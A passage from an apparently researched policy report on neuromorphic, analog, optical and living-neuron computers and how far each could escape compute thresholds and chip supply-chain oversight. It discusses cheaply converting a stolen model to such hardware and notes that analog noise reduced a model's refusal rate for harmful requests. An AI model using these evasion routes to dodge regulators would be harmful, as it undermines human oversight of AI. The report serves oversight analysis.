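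| Granite-3.3 | 8 billion | Compressed on eight H100s | 84 NorthPole cards | 56.8% on 19 tests |

None of these models is near the frontier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. On its six tests, the model on Loihi 2 scored only a little above the 33% or so expected from guessing, while a conventional model with 500 million weights scored 51.1%. SpikingBrain2.0 can also reason step by step, and its best version solved 43% to 47% of the problems from two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, a conventional model of about the same size, solved 73% to 77%.

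The conversions also preserve ability that the original model gained in earlier training. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-7B on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 7.6 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Converting it into SpikingBrain-7B took another 150 billion tokens and about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1% as many. A regulator who counted operations on ordinary chips would have seen nearly all of the computing that went into SpikingBrain-7B.

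But this also means that someone with a finished model can move it to neuromorphic hardware with little computing. The two versions of SpikingBrain2.0, one for text and one that also handles images, took fewer than 7,000 A100-hours in total, or about nine days on 32 A100s. Those chips equal about ten H100s, which the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility. A model a hundred times larger would need roughly a hundred times as much computing to convert in the same way, so the work could take years on that cluster.

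### The three gaps

Spiking chips such as Loihi 2 do create the measurement gap, but at present it affects only inference. Even there, an inspector could estimate the additions per token from the number of weights and how often the neurons fire. Training-compute thresholds still work for all the models in the table, because each was trained on conventional hardware. That would change if someone trained a capable model on spiking chips from the start, but nobody appears to be close to doing so.

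NorthPole's operations are easy to count, but the count understates how useful the chip is. Under the TPP formula, a card scores about 1,700, roughly a tenth of an H100's score. But with 16 users in IBM's test, each card produced about half as many tokens as an H100. An inspector using TPP would therefore underestimate NorthPole's capacity for this kind of work by a factor of about five. Even by TPP, a full rack would count as about 30 H100s, well over the draft treaty's limit of 16.

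The supply-chain gap depends on the chip. Intel makes Loihi 2 on its Intel 4 process, which The Next Platform's *Sandia Pushes The Neuromorphic AI Envelope With Hala Point "Supercomputer"* (2024) describes as the company's version of 7-nanometre EUV. Making it elsewhere on an equivalent process would probably require ASML's EUV machines. NorthPole's 12-nanometre process doesn't need EUV, and the chip uses no high-bandwidth memory, so it avoids two of the main chokepoints for AI accelerators. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made chips of a similar generation since 2019.

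The number of chips needed could also be small. If a model with 500 billion weights took up as much room per weight as gpt-oss-120b, it would fit on about 1,800 NorthPole cards. A standard silicon wafer holds about 65 chips the size of NorthPole's, so the order would come to around 30 wafers, or perhaps twice that after discarding faulty chips. An inspector who looked only for large orders could easily miss it. But designing such a chip is much harder than ordering it. Kashif and colleagues note that neuromorphic chips have high upfront engineering costs and that manufacturers produce them only in small runs. It would therefore make sense to monitor design teams as well as factories for this kind of hardware.

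Neuromorphic chips do not yet make large models easier to hide than ordinary hardware does. The 1,800 NorthPole cards would draw about 200 kilowatts. If Loihi 2 stored the same model at the density it achieved with the 370-million-weight model, it would need about 42,000 chips, or 36 Hala Points drawing up to 95 kilowatts in total. Either machine would be too small for a satellite search to find reliably. But one server with eight H100s has enough memory for the same model at 4 bits per weight and draws only about 10 kilowatts. It would have less total throughput than the NorthPole machine, but it would be easier to hide for someone who only wanted to run a stolen model. To change that, neuromorphic chips would need to fit far more memory in the same space, which is one reason engineers are also trying to do the arithmetic inside the memory.

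## Analog computing in memory and in light

A GPU splits the products in a matrix multiplication among thousands of arithmetic units, while an analog computer can produce the same answer in a single physical pass. Currents add where wires meet, and light adds where beams land on the same sensor. If each current or beam is proportional to an input times a weight, the total is one output of the multiplication. Optical computers do this with light. In-memory computers do it with currents in the cells that store the weights, so they avoid fetching the weights, which slowed the GPUs in IBM's NorthPole test.

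### Multiplying with currents

A crossbar is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage on its row. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into one wire, where they add up.

The following example has two rows and two columns, with input voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The conductances are in microsiemens, so multiplying them by volts gives microamps (µA).

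| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.2 V) | 10 | 20 |
| Row 2 (0.1 V) | 30 | 5 |
| Current out | 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 µA | 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 µA |

The grid does four multiplications and two additions in the time the currents take to settle. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulates arrays of 512 × 512 cells, which do 262,144 multiplications in a single step. A conductance can't be negative, so designers represent negative weights by subtracting the current of a second cell or of a reference column.

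The cells keep their conductance when the power is off. In phase-change memory, heat switches a spot of material between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and a disordered state, which conducts poorly, and there are many states in between. In resistive memory, voltage pulses change how well a thin layer of material conducts.

Keeping the weights in place can save a lot of energy. A researcher quoted in IBM's *Computing with light offers two paths forward for AI* says moving data between chips takes 5 to 10 picojoules per bit, or 40 to 80 for an 8-bit number. Multiplying and adding two such numbers takes only the 0.23 picojoules mentioned earlier.

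### Multiplying with light

Optical computers most often use a device called a Mach–Zehnder interferometer. It splits light between two paths, delays the light in one, and recombines the beams so that they interfere. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of two exits. For example, one setting turns two beams with amplitudes *a* and *b* into beams with amplitudes 0.8*a* + 0.6*b* and 0.8*b* − 0.6*a*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 2, the outputs are 2 and 1. A beam's power is proportional to the square of its amplitude, and the squares add up to 5 before and after, so the total power stays the same.

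A single interferometer can't represent every 2 × 2 matrix, because it only redistributes light. Two meshes of interferometers with a column of dimmers between them can represent any matrix, apart from its overall scale. A mesh with *n* inputs needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 interferometers, or 2,016 for 64 inputs. The light passes through dozens of them in a row and loses a little power in each.

Other designs add up brightness instead of amplitude. Each input sets the brightness of a beam, a modulator dims the beam according to the weight, and a sensor measures the total brightness. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) say in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that this makes calibration simpler and the chip less sensitive to temperature. They also describe microrings, tiny loops that each respond to one colour, which lets several colours carry different numbers through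 the same channel. Microrings take up little space, but the colour each one responds to drifts as it warms up.

Diffraction can compute a neural network's weighted sums without circuitry. Light from each point on a patterned plate spreads out to every point on the next plate, and the patterns act as the weights. This takes very little power, but the weights are hard to change, so it mostly suits fixed tasks such as processing images.

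### Converters, noise and the steps in between

The numbers usually start and finish in digital form, so a digital-to-analog converter turns each input into a voltage or a brightness, and an analog-to-digital converter measures each output. An *n* × *n* array does *n*² multiplications but needs only 2*n* conversions, so the conversion energy per multiplication falls as the array grows. The table assumes one picojoule per conversion, a round number chosen for illustration.

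| Array | Multiplications | Conversions | Conversion energy per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 pJ |
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 | 128 | 0.031 pJ |
| 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 256 | 0.016 pJ |
| 512 × 512 | 262,144 | 1,024 | 0.004 pJ |

On these numbers, the conversions for a 2 × 2 array use over four times as much energy as doing the arithmetic digitally at 0.23 picojoules. The two use equal energy at about 9 × 9, and at 512 × 512 the conversions use about a sixtieth as much as the digital arithmetic.

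Engineers can't keep enlarging the array, though. The sum of 512 products covers a wider range than the sum of two, so the output converter has to distinguish finer differences within that range. According to *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), the power and area of analog circuits rise exponentially with their precision. Long wires also have resistance, which distorts the currents. Designers therefore split a big matrix into tiles. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 64 arrays of 512 × 512, and because each array has its own outputs, the machine makes 32,768 measurements instead of 4,096. Once a matrix is too big for one array, making the model bigger no longer reduces the number of conversions per multiplication.

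Noise limits precision too. An 8-bit number distinguishes 256 levels, so errors must stay below half a percent of the range. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulated memory, a weight had an effective precision of about 4 bits, or 16 levels, one day after programming. Precision falls because the hardware writes each conductance slightly wrong, every reading fluctuates, and the conductance drifts over time. Optical chips have achieved higher precision, but they need constant correction. *A New Kind of Computer*, by the American company Lightmatter, describes circuits that stabilise each of the roughly one million optical elements in the company's processor.

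Neural networks also apply a nonlinear function between matrix multiplications, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without it, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix. Beams of light normally pass through one another without interacting, so most optical machines apply the function electronically, which requires more conversions between light and electrical signals. MIT's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* and an announcement from the University of Pennsylvania describe chips that researchers at the two universities have built to do this step optically, but these are laboratory devices.

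Attention causes a different problem for in-memory computing. Both matrices it multiplies depend on the text the model is reading, so an array would have to rewrite its cells for every new passage. Büchel and colleagues assign attention to digital circuits, as do Karfakis and Gupta. The usual design for an analog AI computer is therefore a digital computer with analog multipliers.

### Language models on noisy memory

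Büchel and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM, tested how much analog noise harms a language model. They used measurements of programming noise from a 64-core phase-change chip to add matching random errors to the weights of two small models. The average score of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights, fell from 70.0% to 62.0% on nine tests. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell much more, from 79.9% to 58.5%. Those problems take many steps, and an early mistake usually makes the final answer wrong.

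The team then trained the models to tolerate noise. Each original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, and a copy learned to match the original's predictions on that text while the team added random noise to its weights. The team also clipped the largest weights at every step. Otherwise, a few very large weights would set the scale for the whole array and push the rest into the lowest conductances, where noise does the most damage. With the same noise as before, the retrained Phi-3-mini averaged 66.2%, and its GSM8K score recovered to 71.4%.

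Retraining took 96 older Nvidia GPUs about 230 hours. That is about 5 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, or a twenty-thousandth of the EU threshold. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) describes a lighter method that leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In simulation, this method raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a reasoning test from 38% to 71%.

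Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by applying a rotation to the weights before loading them and undoing it digitally afterwards. This spreads out large values without changing the mathematics. For example, a rotation can turn the four outputs 10, 0, 0 and 0 into 5, 5, 5 and 5. The largest value is then half as big, so the converter can measure all four on a finer scale. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, scored 74.4% on ordinary hardware and 27.0%, close to guessing, on simulated resistive memory with 6-bit output converters. The rotations and a related adjustment raised the second score to 72.2% and added less than 1% to the number of operations. Larger models recovered better than small ones.

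So someone with a stolen model would need little computing to adapt it to analog memory, far less than the SpikingBrain team used to convert a model into spiking form. The noise might also weaken the model's safeguards. In Büchel and colleagues' tests, the unmodified Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests without noise and 73% with it, although the second figure varied a lot between runs. The retrained version refused 81% with noise.

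Nobody yet has the analog hardware to hold a large model. The results above all come from simulations. Büchel and colleagues report that researchers had confirmed noise-tolerant training on physical chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights. Karfakis and Gupta cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a small transformer, on a 14-nanometre analog chip. A chip with 64 arrays of 512 × 512 cells would hold about 17 million weights, so the 500-billion-weight model in the earlier examples would need around 30,000 chips, compared with about 1,800 NorthPole cards.

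Denser memory could change this. Büchel and colleagues point to designs that stack cells in many layers, like the flash memory in phones, and might fit a trillion weights into a small machine. They cite a projection that such a machine could be up to a thousand times as energy-efficient as a GPU on some models. Karfakis and Gupta cite system studies that project 40 to 140 times the efficiency of an A100. An H100 is nearly twice as efficient as an A100 at peak speed, so that range becomes roughly 20 to 80 times the efficiency of an H100. Loihi 2 fell well short of its projected efficiency, and nobody has tested the analog projections at this scale.

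### Solving equations instead of multiplying

In October 2025, a team at Peking University reported an analog chip that attracted much bolder headlines. It uses resistive memory to solve matrix equations. A crossbar normally multiplies a list of inputs *x* by a matrix of weights *A* to produce *Ax*. This chip is instead given *b* and finds the *x* for which *Ax* = *b*. Amplifiers feed the array's outputs back to its inputs, and the circuit settles at voltages that approximately satisfy the equation. The system then calculates the remaining error, solves for a correction and repeats.

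This method addresses the main weakness of analog computing, its low precision. TrendForce's *Chinese Scientists Developed a Novel Chip, Crossing a Century-Old Hurdle* reports that the chip improved on the precision of earlier analog computing by five orders of magnitude. *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025), an article posted by Peking University, reports that the device already outperforms top GPUs on medium-sized matrix equations. The thousandfold speedup in the article's title depends on future improvements.

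That figure is a poor guide to how fast such a chip could run a chatbot, because language models spend nearly all their time multiplying matrices and hardly ever need to solve an equation. The solver is better suited to scientific computing and to detecting signals in wireless networks, which the team tested. Some training methods do solve matrix equations to choose better steps, but most developers use simpler ones. Manufacturing difficulties and faulty cells also limit how large these arrays can be, according to *BlockAMC* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same university.

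Chinese universities have continued to publish such work. Nanjing University's *NJU team develops record-breaking analog in-memory chip with highest computational precision* describes another high-precision design. In July 2026, Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* described a phase-change chip for networks that model how physical systems change over time, with uses such as medical imaging. Despite the title, the chip is not comparable to a brain or a language model in speed or purpose.

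### Why training is harder

To train a model, an analog array must change its weights as well as use them. It does this with electrical pulses that raise or lower each cell's conductance. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues explain in *Making Analog Training Scale* (2026) that the size of each change depends on the cell's present conductance, and that upward and downward pulses often have unequal effects. If an upward pulse adds 0.010 to a weight and a downward pulse removes 0.012, a pair that should cancel out leaves the weight 0.002 too low. Over millions of steps, such errors can swamp what the model is learning. Memory cells also wear out after a limited number of writes.

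Most weight changes in training are smaller than a single pulse can make, so Wu and colleagues keep a running total of them in digital memory. If each step adds 0.0003 to the total and one pulse changes the weight by 0.010, the controller sends a pulse after 34 steps. It doesn't check whether the pulse had the right effect, but the next training step uses the weight's actual value, so later steps can make up for moderate errors.

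The team also uses digital arithmetic to calculate how much each weight should change. This amount is a sum of contributions from many examples, which mostly cancel. In the paper's illustration, contributions of +10.0 and −9.9 leave 0.1. An error of 1% in either contribution would be about as large as the result.

Wu and colleagues used this method to train five language models from scratch in simulation. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 123.6 million weights, whereas most earlier analog training studies had stopped at a few million. Prediction error fell with model size almost as fast as in digital training, in proportion to N^−0.231, where N is the number of weights, compared with N^−0.238 for the digital models. A model ten times larger would have 41% less error instead of 42%. The analog models were still worse at every size, and the team trained each one only once.

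These training runs were small. If the largest model was trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly as the paper's scaling rule prescribes, its training took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one five-millionth of the EU threshold. The simulated hardware had 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters, which are expensive to build. Wu and colleagues didn't model how much energy or space the converters would use, so they don't claim the machine would be more efficient than a GPU.

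Their design also limits how much training could escape a regulator's count. Of the six operations per weight per token, two run the model forwards, two carry the error backwards, and two calculate the change in the weight. The last two stay on digital chips, as does attention. A training run that takes 10²⁵ operations on GPUs would still need at least 3.3 × 10²⁴ digital ones. A regulator who counted only the digital operations would underestimate the run by a factor of three at most, which is about how far better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training in a year. Even if the analog part used no power, a 10-megawatt training run would still draw more than 3 megawatts.

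An array could in principle remove the limit by updating all its weights at once, with pulses on every row and column. Earlier researchers avoided this method because it might wear out the cells too quickly, and Wu and colleagues argue that transformers need more precise updates than this method can provide.

It's easier to adjust an existing model. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) simulated fine-tuning Llama models with up to 8 billion weights. The original weights stay fixed in the arrays, and training changes only a small added set, so the cells need far fewer writes.

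Optical modulators don't have the same problem with wear. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a 2024 device that could update its weights 60 billion times per second and learned to classify 112 × 112-pixel images. But such a modulator holds a weight only while electronics supply it, so a large model's weights would have to come from ordinary memory. The device performed 120 billion operations per second, about one eight-thousandth the speed of an H100.

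Büchel and colleagues consider analog memory poorly suited to training, but they welcome the trend towards using more compute for inference. They had their noisy models answer each mathematics problem many times and used another model to help choose the best answer. This narrowed the gap between the smaller model and its noise-free original by 3.6 percentage points. Large enough analog machines, if anyone built them, could probably handle the inference in reinforcement learning sooner than they could handle pretraining.

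### What optical processors have done

Lightmatter's processor, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, is the most capable optical AI system with detailed results published by its makers. It has digital control chips and four optical cores, each of which multiplies by a 128 × 128 matrix. It ran ResNet, which recognises images; BERT, an early language model; and a network that plays Atari games. Liu and colleagues report that with ResNet-18 on a standard set of small images, it reached 97.8% of the accuracy of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic without retraining.

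Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations per second and draws 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second, so each processor counts as about 0.066 H100-equivalents. Matching one H100 would take about 15 processors, which would draw about 1,200 watts, compared with the H100's 700. Lightmatter's rack has eight servers with up to eight processors each, for a maximum of about 4.2 H100-equivalents. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would allow about 240 processors.

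This conversion probably overstates the optical machine's performance. Its "16-bit" format uses one scale for a whole block of numbers, and the multiplication is less precise than 16 bits. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a comparison at 8 bits would halve the result to 0.033.

Light is very fast, but the electronics around it limit the processor's speed. Its four 128 × 128 cores do 131,072 operations per pass, counting multiplications and additions separately. At 65.5 trillion operations per second, that is 500 million passes per second, slower than the clock in an ordinary phone. The processor also contains 50 billion transistors, more than half as many as an H100.

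The other main result of 2025 came from Lightelligence, a company with operations in China and Singapore. Physics World reported that its PACE processor has more than 16,000 optical components on one chip and multiplies lists of 64 binary numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, who work for the company, each multiplication takes 3 nanoseconds, with an average precision of 7.61 bits. The company tested PACE on Ising problems, which involve setting many linked switches on or off so that as few links as possible conflict. PACE found solutions about a hundred times as fast as a commercial GPU. Such problems come up in scheduling and design, but a machine that solves them quickly isn't necessarily good at running language models.

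Microsoft's analog optical computer avoids converting results to digital form after every multiplication. Light from tiny LEDs performs the multiplication as it passes through lenses to camera sensors, and analog electronics do the nonlinear step. The result goes round this loop until it stops changing. According to IBM's article, Microsoft tested the hardware with 256 weights on some problems, and with up to 4,096 by reusing the same parts in turn. The tasks included recognising handwritten digits and settling financial transactions. A model with 500 billion weights has more than 100 million times as many as the largest of these tests. Microsoft's researchers have simulated bigger versions on GPUs and hope for a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over today's GPUs, but that gain remains theoretical. In the talk *Analog optical computing for sustainable AI and beyond*, Chu, a member of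 the team, says the machine isn't a general-purpose computer.

The chips that researchers described in 2026 are smaller still:

| System | Size | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | Four 128 × 128 matrices | Image recognition, early language model, Atari | 65.5 trillion operations/s |
| PACE | 64 × 64 matrix | Ising problems | 3 ns per multiplication, 7.61 bits |
| Microsoft | 256 weights, or 4,096 in turn | Digit recognition, transactions, MRI images | Over 99% agreement with its digital simulation |
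| *LightIN* | 4 × 4 matrix | Image recognition, switching, encryption | 1.92 trillion operations/s, 6.22 bits |
| Meyer and colleagues | Nine inputs, three outputs | Neural-network inference | Runs from standard AI software |

*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that is convenient to use because it fits in a standard rack and works with PyTorch, the software most AI researchers use. The LightIN chip uses 1.875 picojoules for each multiplication and addition. Lightmatter's figures imply about 2.4, although the two figures may not include the same electronics, and an H100 at its peak uses about 1.4. These figures give no reason to think that optical chips would help anyone hide a large AI system by cutting its electricity use.

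Industry has so far found light more useful for moving data than for computing. Lightmatter now concentrates on optical connections between conventional chips. IBM researcher Jean Benoît Héroux said that the company uses light only to send data and hopes to bring energy use below one picojoule per bit. If these connections succeed, they will affect oversight mainly by making clusters of ordinary accelerators more efficient.

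### Chips that use noise

Thermodynamic computers use random noise to compute. Their circuits are designed so that random fluctuations follow a chosen probability distribution, and each reading gives a sample from it. A digital computer would have to generate random numbers and do arithmetic on them to produce the same kind of sample. Sampling is useful for AI systems that estimate uncertainty or produce images from random noise.

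Light can also supply the randomness. *Probabilistic photonic computing with chaotic light* describes an optical crossbar whose fluctuating light source makes each measurement both a multiplication and a random sample. Only the electronics limit its speed. PACE also adds noise deliberately when it solves Ising problems, because the noise can move it out of a poor solution. Samples per second would be a more natural unit for such machines than operations per second. They therefore illustrate the measurement gap more clearly than an ordinary crossbar, whose multiplications an inspector can count from the size of the array. But they are still research devices, and none runs a large language model.

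### Which factories would still matter

Analog computing most clearly weakens oversight at the manufacturing stage. Optical chips don't need the finest lithography because their channels for infrared light are about half a micrometre wide. PACE's control chip uses a 28-nanometre process, and Lightmatter's control electronics use a 12-nanometre one. As with NorthPole, neither process requires EUV machines, and SMIC can make chips of both generations. At least one research group has made a small resistive-memory chip on a 180-nanometre process, which dates from around 1999. Microsoft's analog optical computer uses phone-camera sensors, which could not serve as a chokepoint for AI. Microsoft's team chose them, along with LEDs and lenses, partly so that existing supply chains could manufacture the machine, according to LEDinside's *Microsoft’s Analog Optical Computer Cracks Two Practical Problems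 and Shows AI Promise*.

A machine large enough to run a frontier model would need other parts as well:

| Part | In today's devices | In a large machine |
|---|---|---|
| Optical chip or memory array | Older processes are enough | Few faulty parts across thousands of chips, and much denser memory |
| Converters and control electronics | 28 nm in PACE, 12 nm in Lightmatter's processor | Many more of them, but still no clear need for EUV |
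| Digital processor for attention and other steps | Ordinary processors | Probably modern accelerators, or a less efficient substitute |
| Working memory | Ordinary memory | High-bandwidth memory for most optical designs |
| Lasers or LEDs | Commercial components | More of the same |
| Packaging | Chips stacked or mounted very close together | Advanced packaging in large volumes |

Memory is the hardest item on this list for optical computers. Lightmatter's four cores hold 65,536 weights at a time, so to run a 500-billion-weight model, the electronics would have to reload them about 7.6 million times for each pass through the model. Memory speed would limit the processor just as it limits a GPU, and the processor would need the same high-bandwidth memory. Lightmatter says that data transfer would limit efficiency even if computing took almost no energy, and it calls scalable memory an unresolved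 problem.

In-memory computers avoid fetching the weights, but they still need ordinary memory for the record of each user's text. Their bottleneck is making enough dense, reliable analog cells. The stacked designs that Büchel and colleagues mention resemble 3D flash, which the Chinese company YMTC already makes. Adapting a flash factory to analog computing would be a serious engineering project, because each cell would have to produce an accurate current as well as store data. If it worked, a country could run large models without EUV machines or much high-bandwidth memory. That would open a bigger gap in supply-chain oversight than any optical chip has so far.

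Packaging could become a chokepoint for optical machines. Lightmatter's processor joins six chips in one package, and PACE places its optical chip directly on top of the electronics that control it. Lightelligence has named immature optical manufacturing and a shortage of suitable advanced packaging as the main obstacles to larger systems. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* says the company has partnered with the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries and the packaging firm Amkor to manufacture at high volume. Governments could watch such firms, but several countries have packaging companies, and China's packaging industry is large.

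Neither Liu and colleagues nor the article about Peking University's solver mentions American export controls. Liu and colleagues write about the growing demands of AI and the limits of electronic chips. The article stresses energy use and the difficulty of shrinking conventional devices further, though it compares the solver with an Nvidia GPU. Officials who fund the work may still see it as a way round the controls. Whatever the motive, an analog computer that Chinese factories could make with their existing tools would reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia and TSMC.

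## Computers made of living neurons

Technicians grow the working part of a biological computer from human or animal cells rather than making it in a chip factory. The cells sit on a fairly simple chip that exchanges electrical pulses with them. This makes living neurons the hardest alternative to control through chip supply chains or operation counts. They are also the furthest from any dangerous capability. Their best results so far include playing old video games clumsily and finding food in a 6 × 6 grid.

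### Growing a culture and connecting it

The Australian company Cortical Labs has done much of the best-known work. Its chief scientific officer, Brett Kagan, explains in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* that technicians grow the neurons from a small sample of blood or skin rather than taking them from anyone's brain. They turn some of the sample's cells into stem cells, then turn those into neurons. The stem cells keep dividing, so one donor can supply neurons indefinitely.

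Growing a usable culture takes about three months. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a team from Cortical Labs and a European research institute of the carmaker Honda grew neurons for 30 to 40 days and then froze them in liquid nitrogen. The team later thawed the cells and put up to 200,000 on each chip. The cultures then matured for 60 days at 37°C, while staff replaced half of the nutrient liquid three times a week. During this time the neurons connect to one another and begin firing on their own.

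The chip is a microelectrode array, a grid of tiny metal contacts. A computer sends information to the culture by pulsing electrodes, which makes nearby neurons fire. It can vary which electrodes it pulses and how often. It reads the response by counting the small voltage spikes that firing neurons produce in each region of the chip.

### Playing Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022, *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*) connected cultures of roughly a million human or mouse cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in a system they called DishBrain. Eight electrodes on a chip stimulated the cells, and the location and rate of the pulses (4 to 40 per second) indicated the ball's position. Every 10 milliseconds, a computer counted spikes elsewhere on the chip and used the counts to move the paddle up or down.

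The culture received a short, regular burst of pulses when the paddle hit the ball. After a miss, it received four seconds of random pulses, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The design draws on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their surroundings more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should settle into whatever activity avoids the random pulses. Kagan and colleagues also mention the simpler possibility that regular pulses stabilise connections and random ones disrupt them.

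The main experiment covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes. The controls were chips with culture medium but no cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulation that moved the paddle at random. Only the cultures that received both information and feedback improved between the first five minutes and the last fifteen. In those last fifteen minutes, they kept the ball in play for longer than every control group, although the human cultures had started out worse than the chips without cells.

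For this result, the paper reports a t-value (the average improvement divided by its statistical uncertainty) of 6.15 for the mouse cultures and 10.44 for the human ones. Values this high would rarely occur by chance, but they don't measure how well the cultures played. The 138 sessions with human cells also came from only 11 cultures, so they were not fully independent.

A second experiment varied the feedback after a miss. Cultures did not improve significantly when a miss brought a silent pause or when the ball kept bouncing. Even with full feedback, the cultures seemed to relearn the game in every session.

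Many neuroscientists objected to the paper's claim that the cultures showed "intelligent and sentient behavior". Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues defended the negative reaction in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), a letter with 30 signatories. Kagan, Razi and colleagues replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023) that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense. Their original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which is a much lower bar than having feelings. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022), called the experiment robust but described the results as simple circuit responses. For oversight, the cultures' ability matters more than the word used to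 describe it, and their task of keeping a paddle level with a ball takes only a few lines of code.

### How much the software did

In 2023, researchers at Indiana University reported a system called Brainoware, which used a brain organoid, a small ball of tissue that stem cells form when they grow in three dimensions. Brainoware used reservoir computing, in which a computer sends a signal into a complicated network, in this case the organoid, records the resulting activity, and uses software to interpret it. The review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that the system's accuracy at speech recognition rose from about 51% to 78% with training. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* explains that a software layer decoded the organoid's response, so the 78% reflects the performance of the tissue and the software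 together.

The same problem arises with a 2026 demonstration in which 200,000 human neurons played the 1993 shooting game Doom. They ran on the CL1, a commercial unit from Cortical Labs that combines an electrode array with life support. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, wrote the software that linked the neurons to the game. It processed the picture, learned which pulses to send, and converted the resulting spikes into moves. In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) argues that the neurons may have contributed nothing to the play, and quotes Cole's warning that the decoding software can start to choose the moves itself.

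That warning concerned an optional, more complex decoder that Cole did not use in the video. According to the documentation for SeanCole02's *doom-neuron*, the system learned nothing when Cole replaced the real spikes with random numbers or zeros. It also kept improving after he froze the part of the software that chose the pulses. These checks suggest the neurons contributed something, but Cole did not publish figures for the checks. The character the neurons controlled died often in the game, and Cortical Labs itself compared the neurons to a beginner.

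Zhou and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in which the software that sent pulses and interpreted spikes couldn't learn. Their 26 cultures had to find food in a simulated grid. At each step, a sensor detected whether the smell of food was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or elsewhere (to the right or behind). The culture received this reading as a pulse rate, then turned left, moved forward or turned right depending on which of its regions was most active. A culture that acted at random would choose correctly a third of the time.

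The team tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings over about 4,000 hours, then retested the best 64. In the top 1% of results, the share of correct moves started at 39%, stayed between 33% and 39% through the fourth round, and rose to 53% in the fifth and last. In the top 10%, it rose only from 35% to 42%. Picking the highest scores afterwards makes the learning look stronger than it is, although the team reports that the best settings worked on different cultures. Chips without cells stayed at about 10% or below.

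| Experiment | Living part | Work done by ordinary software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain, 2022 | About a million cells | Ran the game, sent pulses, counted spikes | Longer rallies within 20 minutes |
| Brainoware, 2023 | A brain organoid | Decoded the organoid's response | Speech recognition rose from 51% to 78% |
| Doom, 2026 | 200,000 neurons | Processed the picture, learned which pulses to send, decoded spikes | Beginner's play |
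| Grid, 2026 | Up to 200,000 neurons per culture | Sent pulses and decoded spikes by fixed rules | Correct moves rose from 39% to 53% in the top 1% |

With the best settings, the cultures in the grid scored 18% to 25% higher than an artificial neural network that had taken the same number of steps. The network needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. Needing fewer rounds is an advantage when trial and error is risky, as it is for a robot that can break. But the network was small, with only eight units in its hidden layer. The cultures also took 6 to 12 seconds per step, including feedback, while an ordinary computer can simulate many steps per second. A program with three rules could make the right move every time, because the sensor reading shows which move is right.

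Cortical Labs has since announced larger systems. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes HIVE, which links 15 CL1s. The company says the units divided up the work and completed tests more accurately than before. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) describes another demonstration. The survey *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) also covers FinalSpark, whose platform uses small balls of neurons, and a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that trains organoids with feedback.

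### A human brain's worth of neurons

A CL1 can hold about 800,000 neurons and keep them alive for up to six months, according to Scientific American. Each unit costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026). A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so matching that number would take 107,500 units (86 billion ÷ 800,000). The table also shows the result for 200,000 neurons per unit, the number in the Doom demonstration. Its power figures use the median draw that Zhou and colleagues measured, 22.7 watts per unit.

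| | 800,000 neurons per unit | 200,000 neurons per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 107,500 | 430,000 |
| Cost at $35,000 each | $3.8 billion | $15 billion |
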